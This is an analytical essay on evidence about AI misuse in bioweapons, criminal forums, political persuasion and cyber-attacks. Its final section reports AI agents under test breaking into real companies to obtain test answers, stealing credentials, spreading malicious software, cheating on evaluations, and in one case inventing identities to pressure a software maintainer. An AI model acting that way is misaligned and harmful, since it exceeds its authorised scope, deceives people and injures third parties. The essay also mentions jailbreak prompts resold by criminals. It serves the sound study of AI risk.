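Researchers cannot answer his question from the 5.6% success rate alone. They would also need to know how many of 285 genomes would have worked if skilled biologists had varied the natural viruses without AI. AI contributed a great deal if the answer is one, but almost nothing to the success rate if it is 15. The results with resistant bacteria do suggest that the new viruses were useful variations, even if they were not very original.

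Both sides can agree that the designs still had to be built and tested in a laboratory. If each design has an independent 5.6% chance of working, a team must build and test about 40 to have a 90% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, it would need about 2,300. CAS, a scientific information service, expects that as genomes get longer, the number of designs people must build and screen will rise far faster than the cost of computing. That supports the optimists' view that physical work will limit what AI can do in biology, at least until automation makes large numbers of tests cheap.

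Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity scholar at Fordham University, told Scientific American that future AI agents might coach non-experts in biological design, and urged great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life. His warning about non-experts goes well beyond what the experiment showed, because a specialist team selected, built and tested the designs.

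## Whether people who intend harm take up AI, and how fast

The scientists who built the AI-designed phages had skill, equipment and no wish to hurt anyone. AI adds to the danger of an attack only if someone who does want to cause harm uses it. Optimists expect few such people to take up AI, and expect those few to do so slowly. They often appeal to a theory about how technologies spread through the economy, not among attackers.

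### The theory of slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making products, and adopting them. Methods can improve suddenly, but people and organisations need time to change how they work.

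Narayanan illustrates the stages in a set of slides. The criminal equivalents of these stages, which are not his, show what the theory would mean for misuse.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | Possible counterpart in crime |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | The same models |
| Products | A code editor with AI | A chatbot sold without safeguards |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | A fraudster drafting messages |
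| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Gangs reorganised around AI agents |

The last stage can take decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Progress is also slower when errors can do serious damage. Developers could not let self-driving cars learn by crashing, so the cars took over two decades, while the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

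Chatbots seem to have spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption would suggest. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. They reply that a computer cost far more, and that the figures ignore how many hours people spend using AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, even in ordinary work.

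Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They are discussing loss of control of AI, whereas in misuse the power that matters is the attacker's. A chatbot can give someone a virologist's knowledge, but not a virologist's laboratory, suppliers or colleagues. A hacker needs less besides knowledge, because the target is already connected to the internet.

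### What the theory implies for misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that the long causal chain between capability and impact leaves many chances to intervene, so people need not worry as much about how fast capabilities improve. A reader could easily conclude that misuse will be slow too.

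*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, clarifies that the earlier argument about slow diffusion was about jobs. It bases its argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares. It notes that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption".

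"Deployment" can involve very different amounts of work. A hospital that deploys AI has to choose a supplier, protect patients' records and train its staff, while an attacker may only have to open a chatbot account and doesn't need approval from a manager or regulator. Chatbots are already widely used, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Slow adoption of AI by organisations could make misuse worse if attackers adopt it quickly, because most defenders are organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted cyber-attacks. They also say that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only months. If attackers get a new capability after six months and a hospital needs three years to adopt the matching defence, the hospital is exposed for two and a half years. Narayanan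 and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in defences now, such as security testing for hospitals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They doubt that restricting AI models would delay misuse by more than a few months.

Catastrophes also require fewer adopters than economic growth does. Diffusion researchers, following the sociologist Everett Rogers, call the first 2.5% of people to adopt something "innovators". If 1,000 people would eventually use AI to attempt mass murder, 25 of them would be innovators. Twenty-five early users would hardly affect total fraud losses, but one successful release of a dangerous virus could be a disaster. How fast the typical criminal adopts AI is therefore a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

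Rogers's work also gives optimists a better argument than slow diffusion. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies it to cybercrime. People adopt an innovation sooner if its advantage is clear, if it is easy to use and try out, if it fits their needs and values, and if they can see the results others get. A fraudster can test an AI-written message in an afternoon and copy a rival whose messages work. Someone considering a biological weapon cannot easily test one in secret and has almost no successes to copy. Guns and explosives have a long record of killing people, so a terrorist who wants a reliable result has good reason to stay with them.

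### How many people want mass harm

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do seldom have the knowledge and resources for a biological attack. According to Transformer, the average mass shooter in the United States is a man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The FBI attributed them to a government scientist who worked with anthrax, so this seems to be a rare case in which someone had both the skill and the motive.

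Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will make such cases more common by making malicious but otherwise average people more capable. He suspects there are many of them. Optimists can point out that many people already have the relevant training and almost none misuse it.

A rough calculation shows how far that record can reassure anyone. Suppose that 250,000 people have earned doctorates in biology over 25 years and that none of them has carried out a lethal biological attack. With no cases in 250,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about

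3 / 250,000, or 1 in 83,000.

If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, and they were no more violent than the biologists, up to 1,200 of them might attack. The biologists' record is also consistent with a rate so low that nobody would. People with doctorates may be less inclined to violence than people without them. But present evidence of what AI does for novices, including the 2025 laboratory trial, falls far short of supporting the figure of 100 million.

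### AI on criminal forums

Researchers cannot survey people who plan mass murder, but they have collected millions of posts from forums where ordinary online criminals discuss their methods.

The largest study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). Its main sample is 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. The researchers used software to sort the discussions by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 closely. They found much interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled criminals used AI much as other programmers do, for routine coding and checking errors. Beginners got little from AI coding tools, because ready-made attack scripts were already available and easier to use. Beginners also valued the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not replace.

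Hughes and colleagues did find changes in activities that criminals had already largely automated, including social media bots, search result manipulation and some romance scams. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* adds that AI was particularly successful at hiding the patterns that defenders look for. Such successes are harder for outsiders to notice, so counting visible attacks may understate AI's contribution.

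Criminals were also wary of the AI tools sold to them. Dupont and colleagues studied 163 conversations on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025 and found people curious about AI but unsure whether it worked or was safe to use. Many sellers only resold access to a mainstream model with a prompt meant to defeat its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Buyers complained about quality, and they had no consumer protection. Some also worried that the services were recording them, and such records could become evidence against them.

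*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines at which stages of fraud people discuss AI. The researchers collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, and assigned each community to a stage, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. The hacking community produced 18% of all the material but 62% of the material about AI. The two communities concerned with exploiting banks and laundering money produced 5% of all the material but only eight of the roughly 1,000 mentions of AI, compared with the 50 or so expected if every community had mentioned AI at the same rate.

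This resembles the optimists' account of biology, in which AI helps people learn and plan but helps less with the later work. AI use may still spread to the later stages. The 8.8% of Dread's users who were active in three or more stages wrote nearly half of the content, and they could carry methods from the hacking community to the others. Launderers may also use AI without discussing it.

Forum studies cover public talk among mostly low-level criminals, and organised gangs, government hackers and lone attackers may behave differently. The studies also go out of date quickly. When Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to July 2026, it grew to 175,290 discussions. If their coverage of the forums stayed the same, the number of discussions per month matching their search terms had roughly quadrupled since December. Those terms also caught many irrelevant discussions, so the increase is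 only weak evidence of rising interest, and it doesn't prove that use of AI rose.

Company reports fill some of these gaps but have their own weaknesses. Security firms profit from alarm. Dupont and colleagues cite a report from MIT's business school claiming that 80% of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment) used AI, a claim that experienced security professionals quickly debunked. AI developers can see what people do on their own services, but not what someone does with a downloaded model, and they rarely release the underlying data. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to target and attack organisations, and that the model's false statements had hindered them. Anthropic said the AI mostly coordinated existing tools.

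### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Investigators have found chatbot records in a few cases of physical violence. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and slightly injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal acts. In May 2025 a man died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with the main chemical.

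Neither case shows that AI made an attack possible or deadlier. The soldier had military training, and both men could have searched the web. To determine AI's contribution, investigators would need to know what the chatbot told the men, whether they relied on it, and what they would have done without it.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. If attackers resemble everyone else, about one in seven would be a regular user even if AI had no effect on violence, so a growing count of attackers who use AI would not settle whether AI increases violence. It would be better to compare whether attackers who use AI succeed more often or kill more people than similar attackers who don't, but there are too few mass-casualty attacks to make that comparison for them.

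### Three reasons why harm might be rare

If serious AI-assisted attacks remain rare, optimists may conclude that the models are too weak to help or that few people want to use them for attacks, while pessimists may conclude that safeguards such as refusals, classifiers and DNA screening are working. All three explanations are consistent with attacks being rare, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the safeguards failed.

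| Main reason why harm is rare | Attempts after safeguards fail | Successful attacks after safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Models are too weak | Some increase, as people try them | Little change |
| Few people want to do harm | Little change | Little change |
| Safeguards work | Clear increase | Clear increase |

A low number of successful AI-assisted attacks could mean that models are too weak to help or that few people intend harm. Failed attempts can show which explanation is right. If people keep trying to use AI for attacks and failing, better models could be dangerous, but if almost nobody tries, better models matter less. Foiled plots and blocked requests are therefore informative even though they cause little direct harm.

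More than one explanation can be true at once. Hughes and colleagues found evidence that safeguards hold back the criminals they studied, many of whom asked for free access to chatbots without safeguards. Those requests show some intent. But the criminals said little about whether such chatbots had proved useful, which suggests that removing safeguards did not by itself produce a good criminal tool. Similarly, novices gained little in the 2025 laboratory trial even though the developers' classifiers were off.

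Safeguards probably stop casual users more often than determined ones. The security blog Educated Guesswork calls them modestly effective on models that companies host, but notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models that lack them. Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals will always be easy to get around, because a harmful request often looks like a harmless one. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on later defences, such as spam filters and DNA screening.

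Downloadable models provide a partial test of whether refusals have been the main thing preventing biological attacks, since users can remove the safeguards and the best of these models already outscore expert virologists on written tests. If refusals were the main barrier, the danger should already have grown. Transformer reported in 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened. However, these models are recent, and DNA screening is still an obstacle for an attacker even if the model answers every question.

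A short quiet period is also weak evidence about rare events. Suppose that without AI a major biological attack would happen once in 50 years on average, and that unguarded models triple the rate. The chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 98% to 94%. Even ten years without an attack would be only 1.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they tripled the rate. A tripling of fraud would be obvious almost at once, because there are thousands of cases a month.

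## Persuasion: strong effects in experiments, small visible effects from influence operations

Researchers can test AI's persuasiveness directly by having it argue with volunteers and checking whether they change their minds, whereas they cannot release a virus to learn whether AI made it easier to build. In such experiments, AI now shifts opinions more than champion debaters do. Known attempts to sway elections and public debates with AI have had much smaller visible effects. One likely reason is that propagandists have to find an audience, while experimenters pay people to take part.

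### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) appears to report the largest published experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In conversations averaging nine minutes, a model argued for a position chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

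The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (freely available models) | 2.3 |
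| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Picking the best reply raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist may therefore not need the most advanced models, or permission from the companies that run them.

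The small gain from tailoring is evidence against the common fear that AI will sway people by exploiting what it knows about each of them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but in the much larger British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

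The most persuasive models and instructions produced the most checkable claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

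The false claims seem more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People's preferences between candidates move less than their opinions on policy. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate on a scale of 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025). The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise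 psychedelic drugs, the shift exceeded 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions on the measure.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the shifts occurred even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates.

Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, and suggest that AI's effects are on a different scale. The comparison is rough, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a 100-point scale still votes the same way. The advertising figure also comes from real campaigns, where people can look away, while the chatbot figure comes from people who had agreed to pay attention.

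A comparison between chatbots and persuasive videos is fairer when both have the same audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned paid participants to chat with an AI, watch a persuasive video or watch an unrelated one. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, the chatbot was no more persuasive than a three-minute video of a teacher describing his students. In the second, with 5,267 people and three issues, it was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and on one measure it was slightly less persuasive.

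These results may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be, because Chen and colleagues told theirs to listen, show compassion and build rapport, as human canvassers do. In the British experiments, this kind of instruction worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Still, the advertisements' success suggests that part of the effect in persuasion experiments comes from having the audience's attention, whatever the message.

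### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random laypeople, who could win £10. The persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

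| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had studied the AI that beat them, including what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap narrowed slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

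The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say.

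The experiment may have increased that advantage by banning pasted text, which forced the humans to type every reply from scratch. A real campaigner could use prepared answers. But participants' suspicion that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to how often the persuader's claims were false.

The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants also had at most £1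 to lose, and people may be more careful with their savings than with a bonus they have just received.

### How long the effects last

About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month in the 2025 British experiments. In the American election experiment, about a third remained. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation raised support for a policy by 13 percentage points at first and 5 points after about a month.

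In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had argued with AI, debaters or canvassers. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

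These results suggest that most of the fading happens early. About a seventh of the effect was left after ten months, but less than a thousandth would have been left if it had lost 60% of its remaining strength every month. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that a single conversation can leave a small change that lasts for months.

### What influence operations have achieved

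Governments and others run covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for this purpose and has rated some operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. The scale runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for one that leads to a policy change or a call for violence. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, rated higher than 2. They had posted on several platforms without spreading into genuine communities.

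More recent reports show that the operations continue. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described several, including a Chinese one. Their operators typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

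Operators' continued use of AI suggests that they find it useful, perhaps because it saves them time, but it is weak evidence that the output influences anyone. OpenAI can see directly what an operator asks ChatGPT to write, but has to infer from public traces who read the result. A high rating on the Breakout Scale would show that a message had spread, not that anyone believed it. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic says that it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

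Evidence from the 2024 elections points the same way. That December, Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes (pictures, recordings or videos made or altered with AI) and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. About half had no deceptive purpose, and people could have made the rest cheaply without AI. If so, AI added little to the risk from these deepfakes, even if some of them fooled people.

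However, the experiments that found the largest effects used conversations, and the 2024 evidence includes very few of these. Deepfakes and social media posts are not interactive, so the small visible effect of deepfakes that year is weak evidence about chatbots that argue with voters.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI chatbots to hold two-way text conversations. One of their sources is a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. It is evidence that campaigns are trying the method, but because the company is describing its own work, it is not good evidence that the method changed votes.

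### From one conversation to an election

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is hard. Chen and colleagues start from the political scientist John Zaller's observation that people must receive a message before they can accept it. The average effect on a population is then a product:

average shift = share reached × share who hold a conversation × effect of the conversation × share of the effect that lasts

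They estimated the second term by buying advertisements on Meta's social media platforms that offered $1 to anyone who chatted with their bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

Suppose a campaign in a state with a million voters has a chatbot that raises support for its side by 10 percentage points among people who talk to it.

1. The campaign's advertisement reaches half of the voters, or 500,000 people.
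2. At a rate of 0.9%, 4,500 of them hold a conversation.
3. The conversations win over 450 people on balance.
4. If 40% of the effect lasts until election day, a month later, 180 votes remain.

The 10-point effect shrinks to 0.018 percentage points, enough to decide only an extremely close race. The estimate assumes that people who respond to the advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants, but the transcripts in the advertising test suggest the people who responded were less engaged. A rival campaign with its own chatbot could also cancel some of the gain.

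Chen and colleagues compared the cost of this approach with ordinary advertising.

| Method | Cost of exposure | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $50 per 1,000 views | $100 |
| Chatbot, with advertisements on Meta | $3.68 per conversation | $74 |
| Chatbot, with advertisements and a $1 payment | $2.64 per conversation | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 per conversation | $48 |

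Running the AI cost only about 5 cents of the $3.68, and the rest went on advertising. AI has removed the labour of talking to voters one by one, but getting their attention is still expensive.

The cheapest method in the table cannot grow much, because the survey site has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Reaching all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000, if people kept responding at the same rate.

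Chatbots look cheaper than advertising in the table largely because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how well a video's effect in an experiment would carry over to a real advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used 1% for the advertisement, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At 14%, a view costing 5 cents would have a lasting effect of 0.7 percentage points, and the cost per persuaded voter would be

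$0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7.

On that assumption, advertising is far cheaper than any of the chatbot methods. A chatbot with twice the lasting effect would still cost $24 to $37 per persuaded voter. The experts were guessing, so it is still uncertain which is cheaper, but the figures give little reason to expect campaigns that use chatbots this way to overwhelm those that use advertisements.

### Why the visible effects may be too small

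Pessimists can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the known operations represent all of AI's influence. Investigators find operations by the traces they leave, and skilled operators leave fewer. Unlike public posts, private conversations are visible only to the people involved and perhaps the platform. The low ratings could also reflect developers' safeguards, as with other kinds of misuse.

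Two teams of investigators working separately could estimate how many influence operations go undetected by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 operations, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all operations, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have missed about 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Both teams would probably tend to find the same clumsy operations, though, which would make the estimate too low.

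Text messages may also make it easier to start conversations. American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and replying to one takes less effort than following an advertisement to a chatbot. If 5% of recipients held a conversation, the campaign in the example would gain 1,000 votes instead of 180.

AI assistants avoid the problem of finding an audience altogether, because people come to them with questions. Suppose that half of the million voters use an assistant, that a fifth of those users ask it about the election, and that its answers shift them by only 2 percentage points in one direction. If 40% of the effect lasts, the result is

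0.5 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.08 percentage points, or 800 votes.

Each conversation has a fifth of the persuasion bot's effect, but the total effect is more than four times as large. None of these numbers was measured, and the total would be smaller if rival assistants leaned in different directions. People may also consult an assistant many times, which might keep the effect from fading, though the long follow-up did not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most capable systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

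Election results cannot settle how much AI persuasion affects votes, because nobody could separate a shift of 0.08 points from everything else that affects a vote. An election with no unusual swing is good evidence only against a large effect, such as AI moving the whole electorate by 10 points, which would show up in polls and results.

A field experiment could detect a lasting effect of AI persuasion on voters if researchers randomised people after they replied to a message. If researchers instead randomly chose which voters received an AI's text messages, and only 1% of recipients held a conversation, a lasting effect of 4 percentage points among those people would shrink to 0.04 points across the group. With support starting near 50%, the researchers would need about 33 million people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting it. If they randomly assigned people who had already replied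 to either a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one, they would need about 3,300 in each group.

Such an experiment would show whether the effect persists among people who aren't paid to talk. Campaigns could use their own records to report the other missing number, the share of recipients who reply and keep talking. For covert operations, platforms would have to report how many accounts they removed, how many people conversed with those accounts, and for how long. To measure the influence of assistants, developers could publish how often users ask about elections and let independent researchers randomly vary the answers that consenting users receive. If the differences in answers had no effect on users' opinions a month later, pessimists would have much less reason to worry about assistants.

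## Cyber-attack: from simulated networks to real ones

A hacker can do most of the work at a keyboard and needs no cooperation from the target, whereas a campaign that uses chatbots has to find people willing to talk to them. In 2026, AI systems broke into several real organisations during tests that went wrong, which is unusually direct evidence that skills measured in tests can work outside them. It is harder to judge how much damage criminals and governments will do with the same skills, because the AI systems were looking for test answers rather than money or secrets.

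### Puzzles, timed tasks and mock networks

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could solve the expert ones. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

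Puzzles test one skill in isolation, so AISI also measures how long a model can work alone. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but nobody knows by how much because the tasks were too easy to measure their limits. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

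The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, which are mock networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, which includes industrial control systems, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

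By August, four publicly released models had finished "The Last Ones", and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. All four were closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model that Reflection AI used in its biology trial, finished once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

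### What the mock networks leave out

AISI's ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active defenders, but its blog listed no results from one by 26 October.

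A rough calculation shows how much a defender could matter. Suppose that the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that finishes 60% of the time then succeeds at each step about 98.4% of the time. Now suppose that each step also has a chance, a, of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of finishing becomes

0.6 × (1 − a)^32

| Chance that a step sets off an alarm that ends the attack | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
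|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The alarm rates are hypothetical, and a careful attacker would avoid the steps most likely to trigger an alarm. But with even a 5% chance of an alarm at each step, a model that usually finishes would fail about seven times in eight.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI limited the computing power available for each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with more computing power might do better. Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may lack the skill being tested, but the cheating may also reveal a more worrying skill, as happened that same month.

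### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents were attempting a hard hacking test and took the answers to it from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and ran them without the classifiers it uses in its public products.

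Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (such as passwords and keys). The company found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users rely on. When it published this account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. Independent investigators at METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

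OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into real systems, as it reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three organisations were victims:

- At one company, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious case.
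- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had not switched on the classifiers and monitoring it uses in public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

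Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public records. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's statement that the model stopped each time before doing further damage. Meta disclosed a similar case in August and said it did not involve a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Neither article reports whether safeguards were off or what Meta's model gained access to.

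AISI had its own incident in July, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm.

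### What the break-ins settle

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face case that the abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". That is now hard to dispute for some targets. Hugging Face had a security team and AI-assisted detection, whereas AISI's ranges have no defenders. The agents still got in using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend before the company stopped them.

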